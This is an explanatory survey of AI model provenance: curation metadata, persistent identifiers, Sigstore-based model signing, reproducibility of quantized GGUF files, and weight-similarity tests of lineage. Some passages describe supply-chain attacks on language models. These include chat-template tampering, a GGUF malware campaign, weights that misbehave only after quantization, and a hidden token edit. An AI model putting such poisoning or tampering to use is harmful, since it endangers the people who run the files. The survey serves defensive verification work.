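Librarians need much of the same information about a model's origin before they can cite or preserve it. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) examined whether public records contain this information. They collected metadata from 191,375 Hugging Face repositories in May 2026, along with 2,214 papers on compact models and on derivatives such as merged, quantized and distilled models. They scored each paper's evidence about the upstream model, the material released, and the links between the paper and that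 material.

Of the papers, 90.7% had at least one useful clue. Only 18.1% had both usable evidence about the upstream model and released code or files, and 6.1% met the stricter standard of a direct link and an asset such as a checkpoint or dataset. Most of the papers that met the first standard but not the stricter one, 265 in all, offered code or a training recipe but no such asset. Many links were also too vague to use. Lu and colleagues could match only 5.6% of the papers to a particular Hugging Face repository, although 10.5% linked to the site.

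Even 6.1% is generous for lineage, because a paper could qualify by naming a model family without the exact parent. When an expert on the team reviewed 200 papers, 79% had enough evidence to place the model in a family, but only 28% clearly established a single primary family. Merges were hard even to recognise, and the expert confirmed 55% of the labels for merged or mixed repositories, compared with 100% for fine-tuned and quantized ones.

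Lu and colleagues selected the repositories with search terms, so their percentages do not describe the whole hub. A single expert judged each sampled case. They counted only public evidence, so a laboratory with excellent private logs would score the same as one with none, which is reasonable for a study of what a library can use.

They propose a record with seven fields: the kind of model, its packaging, its relation to the paper, its relation to the upstream model, the strength of the evidence for that relation, the assets released, and the licence. Distinguishing a parent model from a distillation teacher or a model used only for comparison would remove much of the confusion they found. But none of the fields holds a hash or a commit identifier, so a publisher could replace the weights without changing any entry.

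### Persistent identifiers

A digital object identifier (DOI) is a registered name like those that journals assign to articles. A registry links the name to a web address, which the publisher can update if the item moves, so old citations keep working. Hugging Face introduced DOIs for models in 2022 and required owners to contact its staff before deleting, renaming or hiding a repository that had one, which makes a sudden disappearance less likely. But a DOI contains no hash, so downloaders cannot use it to check whether the files behind it have changed.

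A SWHID, by contrast, is a hash of the content itself, which can be a file, a folder or a commit. Anyone with a copy can recompute it without consulting a registry or trusting the site the copy came from. Software Heritage, a non-profit source-code archive, developed the identifier, which became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, in 2025. For a model, the publisher has to specify whether the folder contained the weights or only Git's small pointers to them, because the two give different SWHIDs.

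A release can use a DOI to help people find the model and a SWHID to let them verify the files they download. Neither identifier preserves the files. Anyone can compute a SWHID for weights that no archive holds, and if the hub's copy disappears, the SWHID is useful only if someone else has kept a copy.

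## How model files are signed and what a signature proves

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone saved the hash, but the file may have been wrong from the start (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). A digital signature ties the hash to a signer. The signer computes the signature from the data with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if the data has changed or if someone signed with a different key.

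### From a folder of files to a signature

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open standard for signing AI models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published it in 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes through the whole process with a small model from IBM's Granite family.

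The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the paths and hashes in a manifest, and signs the whole manifest once. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another, and every signature would still be valid.

Next, the program writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. The statement has a subject, which lists the files and their hashes, and a predicate, which contains whatever the signer asserts about them. OMS signatures contain very few such assertions so far. The developers plan to add model card information to the predicate, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the main signing tool.

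The program then signs the statement and puts the statement and signature in a wrapper called an envelope. The envelope goes inside a bundle, which also holds what others need to verify the signature, such as the public key or a certificate. The publisher stores the bundle next to the model as a small separate file, usually named model.sig, so signing doesn't change the model files.

To verify a download, the same program checks the signature on the statement, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. Suppose a publisher signs a release of three files. Someone with access to the hub account then edits the configuration and adds a program, loader.py. The comparison would come out like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

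| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match |
| config.json | a05b | e913 | Changed |
| tokenizer.json | 39d2 | 39d2 | Match |
| loader.py | None | 52f8 | Not in the manifest |

The signature on the manifest is still mathematically correct because nobody changed the manifest, but the release fails verification. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), counts a model signature as valid only if every component matches. The intruder could write a new manifest that matches all four files but could not sign it without the publisher's key.

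An attacker could easily delete model.sig, so Kliukovkin wants servers to refuse any model whose signature is missing or invalid. A verifier can also weaken the check by accident. The verification program accepts a list of paths to ignore, which is useful for Git's own files, but any file on that list can change without being detected.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that when only the weight files are signed, an attacker can use the chat template and configuration to change how the model behaves while every signed hash still matches.

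However, a signature that covers the whole folder usually covers the model card too, so correcting a typo in the card makes verification fail until the publisher signs again. Publishers edit cards often, and users who see many harmless failures may start to ignore them. Signing each new version would avoid this and produce the fixed, dated versions of the card that archivists ask for.

Hashing takes up nearly all the time needed to sign a large model. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), some of whom built the signing tool, measured this in the ICML position paper *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. A server with 128 virtual processors took about 32 minutes to hash the 2,276-gigabyte repository of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and signing added 0.6 seconds. A 14-gigabyte model took less than a second to hash.

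These delays matter more to users who check a model every time they load it. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel warn that checking 100 gigabytes on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. They propose hashing on the graphics processors that run the model. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built such a system and found that it ran up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor.

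### Keys, certificates and login identities

OMS lets the publisher choose the signing key. The simplest option is a key pair that the publisher generates and keeps. Downloaders must then get the public key from somewhere an attacker does not control. The publisher must guard the private key for as long as anyone trusts it, because a thief who copies it can sign altered models in the publisher's name.

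A certificate helps users identify the right public key. It is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a named organisation. IBM uses one for its newer models, and IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check that it traces back to DigiCert, a commercial authority. NVIDIA also signs with a certificate, but its instructions have users download it from the same online catalogue as the models. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace both, so a user is safer with a copy of the certificate saved earlier.

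Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, replaces long-lived keys with single-use ones. A developer's computer creates a key pair, and the developer logs in with an existing Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account, typically to its email address. The certificate is valid for ten minutes. The computer signs the model, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key.

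To verify the model, a downloader has to specify which account and login provider to expect. If the downloader accepted any valid Sigstore signature, an attacker could sign with their own account. An automated training system can also sign, and the certificate then names the system instead of a person.

No private key remains after signing for a thief to steal, but the signer must still protect the login account, because anyone who takes it over can get a certificate in the owner's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, so account theft is a realistic worry. If a hub automatically signed every upload on behalf of the account that sent it, a thief with a stolen token might get a valid signature just by uploading a file.

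### What the transparency log adds

A transparency log is a public list to which its operator can only add entries. Sigstore's log, Rekor, records signing events. It hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry, about 20 for a log of a million entries. The signature bundle includes this proof, so a downloader can check it offline.

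The log dates each signature independently of the publisher. It also lets publishers look for signatures they did not make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who signs a model as if the company had released it. The log would not stop the employee, but the company could find the entry if someone was monitoring the log. The tool's documentation tells signers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity.

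The log can expose a publisher that shows different models to different users, but it cannot prevent this, so Google (2025) overstates its effect by arguing that the log rules it out. A publisher could sign two sets of files under one model name and send each to a different customer. Both signatures would pass, but both would also be in the log, so the publisher would risk discovery. Meiklejohn and colleagues modelled their proposal on the older log for website certificates, which they say makes misconduct detectable but does not prevent it.

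### What a valid signature shows

A valid OMS signature shows that someone who controlled a particular key or account approved the manifest, and that the downloaded files match it. If the signer used the log, the signature also shows when the log recorded it. A valid signature is good evidence for two of the seven criteria, identity and integrity. Evidence for the other five depends on what else the publisher has documented.

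The signer need not have made the model, so IplanRio could have validly signed its blend under its own name. CoSAI lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, because nobody can pass off a model as the work of a developer who signs everything. That protection does not help Nex-AGI, which complained that someone else had taken credit for its work. A dated log entry for Nex-N2-Pro could have shown that Nex-AGI had those exact files first, but it would not have shown their connection to Rio's merged files.

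A signature also does not show that the signer approved the right files. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. An accidental mix-up like the one IplanRio described would also show up as a difference between the two signed manifests.

The same weakness helps attackers who reach the files before the signer does. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders altered the company's software while it was being built, and SolarWinds then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI mentions the attack as an example of what leaked signing keys can lead to, but the intruders didn't need a leaked key. A developer could likewise sign a sabotaged model if an intruder had got into its training cluster.

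The signature on a flawed model stays valid after the publisher finds the flaw and releases a corrected version. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage can put back the old version, or substitute a different model by the same signer, and the signature check will still pass. He proposes that users specify the model's name and version as well as the signer, but leaves open how to prove that a version is current.

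The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software updates, addresses that question by using separate keys. As Nesbitt explains, one key signs the list of current files, another signs a version number that can only increase, and a third signs frequent, short-lived confirmations that the list is up to date. A computer that has received version 8 rejects version 7, and it detects when the confirmations stop. Only the third key has to be online, and a thief who stole it could not add or change any files.

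The log does not record which hub a file came from either. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a package that its publisher uploads to two sites has the same signature on both, so a signature does not establish a chain of custody. A quantized copy has different bytes, so the original signature does not cover it and it needs its own. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this gap.

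### Signing claims about the model

A signature can also cover a statement about the model, and the signed statement is called an attestation. *Software attestations*, from SLSA, a framework for securing software production, describes attestations as a generalisation of plain file signing.

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claims about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, and this is the kind OMS signatures carry now. A provenance claim states the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim states something else about it, such as a test score. All three end with the words "as attested by identity A". Users decide which identities to believe about which subjects, and they stop believing a signer found to have made a false claim.

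This arrangement depends on users being able to find false claims. Someone can check a test score by repeating the test, but checking claims about the training process is much harder. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so a matching hash does not show that the process described in the attestation produced the file.

Even so, signed claims would have helped in the Rio case. If IplanRio had signed its first model card, anyone could check the surviving third-party copy against the signature, and IplanRio could not plausibly disown the text. CoSAI also wants developers of derived models to link their signatures to those of the parent models. Users could then trace a model's lineage automatically, but only through the parents the developer chose to name.

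Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way for developers to make checkable statements about their training data without publishing it. The developer treats the data as a list of items, each a single document or an entire dataset. For every item, a secret key determines a position in a tree of hashes similar to the one in the transparency log. The developer stores a hash of the item, mixed with a random number, at that position. Publishing the tree's root hash with the model commits the developer to the list.

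A novelist might later ask whether a certain book is on the list. The developer computes the book's position, proves that it used the right key, and either reveals the matching entry or shows that the position is empty. The novelist learns nothing about the other items, because the secret key hides the order and the random numbers hide the contents.

The proof covers only the list, so a developer who trained on the book but left it off could still correctly prove that it isn't listed. The match also has to be exact, so an edition with different line breaks would count as a different item. The scheme does make the developer commit to an answer before anyone asks the question, which a model card does not.

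### Who signs and who checks

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 2% of models on the hub used the feature. They point out that Sigstore spares developers from managing keys, and they suggest that hubs could make uploading a signature with each model the default. Some object that signing takes too much computing time, which their timings largely rebut. Another objection is that AI tools change too quickly for a standard, and they reply that hubs can adopt signing before the training software stabilizes.

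NVIDIA has gone furthest among the hubs. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, where signed models have a badge. However, a separate NVIDIA security document describes complete coverage of the catalogue as an eventual goal. NVIDIA also signs the models it publishes from other developers. *Model Signature Verification* gives the example of checking Meta's Llama 3.1 against NVIDIA's certificate, which shows that NVIDIA published those files but is not a statement from Meta.

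Kaggle, Google's model hub, tried signing models automatically under the uploader's account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) calls the work an experiment and describes a prototype in which the hub checks each signature and displays the result.

Individual developers decide whether to sign their models on Hugging Face. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, signs all its Command models there, according to its *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). IBM signs its Granite language models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses. The signing tool was still labelled "Alpha" in October 2025. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a complete release.

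Verification lags behind signing. NVIDIA's software for running models compares downloaded files with expected hashes automatically, but users have to check the signature themselves by finding the right version, downloading the model, signature and certificate, and running a separate command. Kliukovkin likewise found that signature checks on downloads still have to be enforced manually. Red Hat ships an add-on that checks signatures on server clusters, but an administrator has to install it and specify which models it should check. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious hub altering a model holds only for users who verify signatures, which is still an extra task for most of them.

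### Keeping signatures valid

A Sigstore certificate expires after ten minutes, but the signature can still be verified later. The verifier uses evidence in the bundle to check whether the certificate was valid when the log recorded the signature. A person with the model, the bundle, the verification software and a saved copy of Sigstore's public keys could run this check even if the service had shut down.

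Signatures made with an ordinary key or certificate are bundled with the public key or certificates but no log entry, so the bundle contains no independent evidence of when the signature was made. Once a certificate has expired or a key has leaked, a verifier may be unable to tell an earlier signature from a later forgery. The publisher can prevent this by obtaining an independent timestamp when signing.

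A certificate can also name an account that no longer exists. To verify Granite 4.2 and earlier models, users have to specify a particular IBM email address and IBM's login service. The check would still work if IBM shut that service down, but users would need to know which address to expect, and today they learn it from a web page that IBM can change. IBM has already switched to DigiCert certificates for Granite 5.0 onwards, so the page now has two sets of instructions. Anyone who archives a signed model should archive the instructions too. If a company's email domain lapsed, a stranger who bought it might obtain new certificates for the old address, and only the dates in the log would distinguish them from the company's certificates.

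Advances in codebreaking are a slower threat. By default, Sigstore signs with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public one. Adding timestamps that use stronger algorithms would renew the evidence if someone keeps the weights bit for bit, but someone also has to add the timestamps, perhaps long after the developer has lost interest.

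The US already has standards for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. One of them, ML-DSA, is based on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A publisher who signs with it depends on those problems remaining hard to solve.

Model publishers can hedge more easily than most because the signature is a separate file, so they can add a second one without changing the weights. Another US standard, SLH-DSA, relies on hash functions rather than lattices. Its signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes, which is a burden for some uses but trivial beside hundreds of gigabytes of weights. However, the documentation for version 1.1.1 of the signing tool describes only elliptic-curve keys, so a publisher using that version would need other software for the second signature.

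## Linking quantized copies to the signed weights

Many people who run an open-weight model on their own computer download a quantized copy instead of the files its developer signed. The copy is often in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file. GGUF comes from llama.cpp, an open-source program that also powers local AI tools such as Ollama, LM Studio and Jan (Sun, 2026, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*). Some developers make their own quantized copies, and IBM's *gguf* describes an automated system that does this for the Granite models. But a third party usually does the conversion, and the developer's signature does not cover the result.

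Linking a quantized copy to the signed weights requires showing that an honest conversion of those weights produces exactly that file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), Liu and Tsai measured how often outsiders have enough information to show this, then tried it themselves on a handful of models.

### What determines the converted file

llama.cpp's quantizer divides each tensor into small blocks. In the 4-bit formats it stores a whole number from 0 to 15, called a code, for every weight, and a scale that the whole block shares. Some formats add a minimum value for each block. In the simplest case, multiplying the code by the scale gives back an approximate weight. With a scale of 0.0200, a weight of 0.131 works out at 6.55 steps, so it gets code 7 and comes back as 0.140. With a scale of 0.0202 the same weight works out at 6.49 steps, gets code 6 and comes back as about 0.121.

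For most of the popular formats, the program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error over the block. The result depends on more than the original weights, and Liu and Tsai list five inputs:

- the source weights, usually a 16-bit GGUF file that the converter has already made from the developer's release;
- the recipe, which sets the format of each tensor;
- the calibration data, called an importance matrix, which the converter collects by running the model on sample text and which tells the search which weights matter most;
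- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata, which go into the same file;
- the environment, meaning the llama.cpp release, the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic.

Surprisingly, the environment can change the output even when the program and data are the same. Liu and Tsai repeated each of 16 conversions ten times on one machine and got identical files every time. But when they converted the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor, the files differed for three of the four formats they tried. Only the 8-bit format, which involves no search for a scale, matched.

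### How rounding changes stored weights

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. To compute a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can use a single instruction, fused multiply-add, that rounds only at the end. NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026) works through x² − 1 for x = 1.0008, keeping five significant digits. The exact square is 1.00160064. Rounding it to 1.0016 and then subtracting 1 gives 0.0016000, while the fused instruction gives 0.0016006, which is closer to the exact answer, 0.00160064. (NVIDIA prints both results ten times too small, but the comparison holds.) The standard for computer arithmetic allows either method, and which one a program uses depends on the processor and how the code was compiled.

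A difference this small matters when two candidate scales are almost equally good. One build may use the first scale and the other build the second, which gives every weight in the block a slightly different value. Some weights also get a different code, as in the example with 0.0200 and 0.0202, though real shifts are usually much smaller. In the 4-bit file Liu and Tsai examined, fusing changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by about 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. These changes are harmless in themselves, but they make the hashes differ.

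When a compiler setting turned fusing off, all four formats matched across the two machines. This appears to have a negligible effect on how well the model predicts text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with fusing off and 10.744 with it on, a difference about the size of its standard error. The test covered one small model in one format on one collection of text, so it would be worth repeating on others. The developer of ggufpacker, a tool for repeatable conversions, had already traced the problem to fusing and proposed that llama.cpp turn it off by default. The proposal was still open in September 2026.

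### What popular repositories disclose

Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that held no GGUF model weights. For one file from each of the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could obtain the source weights and the calibration data, and whether the publisher had recorded the quantizer's version and the build environment. No repository met all four conditions.

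This result was partly unavoidable, because GGUF has no standard field for the software release or the build environment. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, where publishers could have put this information. The llama.cpp release appeared on 19 cards, 18 of which came from two publishers' standard templates. None listed the compiler, the processor type or the fusing setting used for the conversion.

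The figure of 0 out of 198 therefore measures disclosure and does not show that the files are impossible to reproduce. Someone willing to guess the environment could reproduce at least three of them. Under a looser rule that ignored the environment, 148 repositories had retrievable sources. That rule is generous because it counts a repository if its declared base model has public weights, but for a fine-tuned model those are the parent's weights, not the ones the converter used. When Liu and Tsai required the repository itself to include a full-precision file, the number fell to 111.

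### Rebuilding eight files

For the trial, Liu and Tsai chose four repositories from one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository held a Qwen model, with its full-precision file, its importance matrix and the llama.cpp release bartowski had used. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each repository, eight files in all.

With only the information on the card, they reproduced one of the eight. Part of the reason was the recipe. The cards described the 4-bit files as "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard preset, but for the three Qwen3.5 models bartowski had departed from the preset, keeping some tensors at 32 bits and giving others 5, 6 or 8. An outsider can read these choices from the finished file, but running the preset does not reproduce them. The other missing item was the fusing setting. For the smallest model's 4-bit file, which has 335 tensors,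 the number that matched on the Arm machine shows the effect of each:

| Build on the Arm machine | Standard preset | Publisher's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with fusing | 140 | 193 |
| Fusing turned off | 260 | 335 |

On x86, the default build for these releases doesn't fuse, so the recipe was enough there. With both items settled, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on Arm. Two of the Arm failures were trivial, since in each only one tensor differed, and its blocks of zeros had different codes for the same value. The file that failed on both machines came from an older llama.cpp release that is compiled for the exact processor it runs on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations and never matched more than 170 of that file's 339 tensors.

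Liu and Tsai could not reproduce the calibration data for the smallest model, even though they ran the sample text linked from its card through the same model with the same release. Their importance matrix had the right structure and the right token counts in all 186 entries, but no entry had identical values. The typical difference was about 5 parts in 100,000. Their two machines also produced different values from each other, and turning fusing off made no difference on Arm. An importance matrix is built from very long sums, and NVIDIA shows that adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounded total, so a different order of addition is a plausible cause. Bartowski may also have used a graphics processor, which the study did not test. The discrepancy changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the finished file. A converter who wants others to be able to rebuild a file therefore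 has to publish the importance matrix itself, not just a link to the text.

All four repositories came from one publisher and one model family. A fifth repository, bartowski's conversion of an IBM Granite model, gave the same result on x86, where 263 of 363 tensors matched under the preset and all 363 matched under the publisher's recipe.

These comparisons covered tensors only. Liu and Tsai left out the metadata because the quantizer records in it where the importance matrix was stored on the converter's disk. That is sensible in a study of rounding, but a user needs to check the entire file. Düzgün scanned almost 3.3 million repositories and found five malicious ones (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). In the main campaign, the attacker put a Windows trojan after the last tensor and later changed the chat template so that the model would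 print the command to unpack it. Every tensor in such a file could match a clean rebuild. Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of the files was still available from Ollama's library on 29 November. KIberblick identified the file by its hash.

### Three ways to vouch for a conversion

The easiest remedy is for the converter to sign the finished file. Like any signature, this proves only who approved the file. That is useful if the converter is also the developer, as IBM is for Granite. But a third party who inserted a backdoor into the weights could also validly sign the result, and nothing would connect that signature to the developer's.

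Liu and Tsai recommend that the converter sign a manifest of all five inputs, with hashes of the source weights and the importance matrix. The manifest alone proves only what the converter claims to have used. If somebody else repeats the conversion and gets the same hash, that shows the file is what this software makes from these inputs, whether or not the converter is honest. Few users would repeat the conversion themselves, so Liu and Tsai want independent rebuilders to publish signed results in a transparency log. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false claim. Existing formats could hold such a manifest, and SLSA's already has general-purpose fields for inputs and build settings, but none of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires a converter to record everything a rebuilder needs.

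This chain has a gap at its start because the developer signs the original release, while the source file in the manifest is normally the converter's own 16-bit version, which that signature does not cover. Someone has to reproduce that 16-bit conversion as well. Liu and Tsai did so for one further Qwen model and matched the published 16-bit file exactly, which is encouraging but only one case.

Checking a random sample of blocks would save little work. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks, a rebuilder who checks k of them misses the change with probability at most e^(−km/N). A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. For a 95% chance of detecting a change to 100 blocks, the rebuilder must check roughly 810,000 blocks. Detecting a change to a single block with the same probability requires checking 95% of the file. The rebuilder still has to download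 all the source weights to check them against their hash.

Accepting a near match is worse than requiring an exact one. A rebuilder who does not know the original environment has to tolerate some differences, and Liu and Tsai estimate that this tolerance could hide about two million small, scattered edits in a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They also made a targeted edit to the numbers representing a single token, after which the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical checks detected this edit, but an exact comparison would have.

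The third remedy is to run the conversion in a trusted execution environment, which is isolated hardware that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. If the hardware is sound, the statement proves that the conversion took place as described without anyone repeating it, but not that the program was a good one. Liu and Tsai would keep this remedy for cases where exact rebuilding is impossible, which may include methods that quantize on graphics processors. For llama.cpp, where a rebuild needs only an ordinary processor, the manifest seems the better choice because users don't have to trust a chip maker.

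### Debian's experience with reproducible builds

Debian, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, has worked on the same problem for more than a decade. Its source code is public, but most people install ready-made programs and cannot tell whether these came from that code. Under the project's definition, given in *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit. Debian's build machines save a description of the environment with each package, and a separate service uses it to rebuild what Debian distributes. In May 2026 the service could reproduce 97.2% of the coming release for ordinary PC processors. Levsen wants other people to run their own rebuilders too, so that users do not have to put all their trust in one person.

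That month Debian also began to enforce the practice. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that new packages must be reproducible to enter the coming release, and that packages already in it may not become less reproducible. A follow-up message, *Re* (Gevers, 2026), allows exceptions and distinguishes two kinds of test. One deliberately varies the build conditions to see what breaks. The other uses the recorded environment to check the programs people install, and Gevers considers this the test that matters to users.

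Quantized models need the second kind of test, but they currently lack the record that makes it possible. In Debian, according to Levsen, two builds usually differ because of timestamps and folder names, which developers can strip out without affecting the program. In a quantized model the differences are in the weights themselves, so converters have to standardise the arithmetic or record how they did it. Debian can also refuse a package, whereas anyone can upload a conversion to a hub.

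Levsen points out that insecure software stays insecure even when its build is reproducible, and the same is true of weights. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once converted to GGUF. The conversion itself is correct in that case, so every honest rebuild would produce the same harmful file.

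## Testing from the weights whether one model descends from another

Rebuilding a quantized file can confirm where it came from only if the converter names the source. When a model card leaves out a parent, as Rio's did, an outsider has to look for ancestry in the weights. Nex-AGI did this by hand for two suspected parents. Since 2025, research groups and companies have published more general tests, which differ mainly in how well they distinguish descent from coincidental resemblance and detect descent that someone has deliberately disguised.

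### Why a fine-tuned model resembles its parent

Before training a model from scratch, a developer fills the network with random numbers. Training adjusts these numbers but doesn't put the network's parts into a standard order. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small sets of weights that respond to some pattern in the text. If the 17th unit of a layer responds to dates in one model, the 17th unit of that layer in another model trained from scratch is no more likely than its neighbours to respond to dates, even if both models have the same design and training data.

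Fine-tuning usually shifts the parent's weights only slightly, so each unit keeps its place and most of its values. A model trained separately from a new random start would not end up with the same values in the same places, so a close match is strong evidence of a shared origin.

### Two ways to measure similarity

The simplest measure writes out the weights of each model as one long list and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

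cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a parent has the weights (0.20, −0.10, 0.05, 0.15) and its fine-tuned child has (0.22, −0.09, 0.04, 0.15). Multiplying the matching weights and adding the results gives 0.0775, and multiplying the two lists' lengths gives 0.0777, so their cosine similarity is 0.0775 / 0.0777, or 0.997. An unrelated model with the weights (0.10, 0.15, −0.20, 0.05) scores 0.03 against the parent. With only four weights, an unrelated model could easily score much higher by chance, but with a million random weights, a typical chance score is about 0.001.

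Real models behave much like the example. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, measured 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a 4-bit quantized copy, and 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

Cosine similarity works only if the two models have the same shape. A coarser measure avoids this by taking the standard deviation of the weights in each layer, which describes how widely they spread around their average, and then correlating the two models' values across the layers. Here is an invented example with four layers:

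| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 1 |
| B | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.061 | 0.051 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.50 |

In thousandths, A's values differ from their average by −5, −1, 5 and 1, and B's by −9, −3, 11 and 1. Multiplying these in pairs and adding the products gives 104. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(52 × 212), gives a correlation of 0.99. B's weights are about twice as large as A's, but overall scale doesn't affect the correlation. C is unrelated to A but still scores 0.50, partly because both have their lowest value in the first layer. Networks of similar design often share such patterns.

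### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

In July 2025 a group called the Honest AGI Community used this second measure to accuse the Chinese company Huawei of copying. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Each attention layer has four weight matrices, and the correlations were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had copied Qwen's layers into a larger network with many expert sub-networks and trained the result further. Bin Adil and Aamir report that Huawei denied deriving Pangu from Qwen.

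On its own, 0.927 is hard to interpret. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued over the number for days, until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models. Yoon and colleagues had scored twelve models against one another, and most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The usual significance test for a correlation doesn't help, because it checks whether the true value is zero, and unrelated language models score well above zero.

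Pangu's score is far outside the common range, but pairs within the Qwen family scored anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Some of that resemblance may come from shared training methods rather than shared weights, so Pangu's score is weaker evidence of descent than it first appears. Yoon and colleagues call a coincidence extremely unlikely but don't estimate its probability.

Yoon and colleagues have other evidence that Pangu descends from Qwen. The two models' feed-forward layers also match closely, and a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled kept the pattern of its smaller parent. Pangu's different tokenizer is evidence against descent. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei gave random starting values to the tokens that did not match, but they did not test this. The comparison was a good reason to ask Huawei for its training logs, but it does not prove descent. The accusers' repository also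 went offline, which made it harder for a neutral party to rerun the analysis.

### Tools that search for a parent

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA so that anyone can repeat such a comparison. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a scan reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It samples about half a million weights of each kind, at the same positions in every model, which is enough to estimate the cosine similarity closely. A formula combines this similarity with the standard deviations, the singular values of some matrices (how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions), and the small vectors that normalize each layer's input to give a score from 0 to 1. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and suggestive evidence between 0.50 and 0.90.

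Bin Adil and Aamir's benchmark compared 15 models whose publishers had documented the parent with 8 candidate parents. Two of the 15 were included to check that the tool gives no verdict when it cannot compare the weights properly. The other 13 each provided one true pair, and the researchers collected 107 false pairs from different model families. The tool found the right parent all 13 times and reported no false match.

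The lowest score for a true pair was 0.943 and the highest for a false pair was 0.660. The 0.660 score falls in the suggestive range, although Bin Adil and Aamir describe that range as empty. They also warn against reading a score as a probability, because they fitted the formula to small artificial models.

Cisco, the network equipment company, offers a similar free tool, the Model Provenance Kit. It compares five features of the weights, including sampled values and the geometry of the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. Cisco tested it on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and it classified 107 of the 111 correctly, or 96.4%. The four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers of half the width, or replacing the whole vocabulary. This suggests that all four were related pairs the tool missed.

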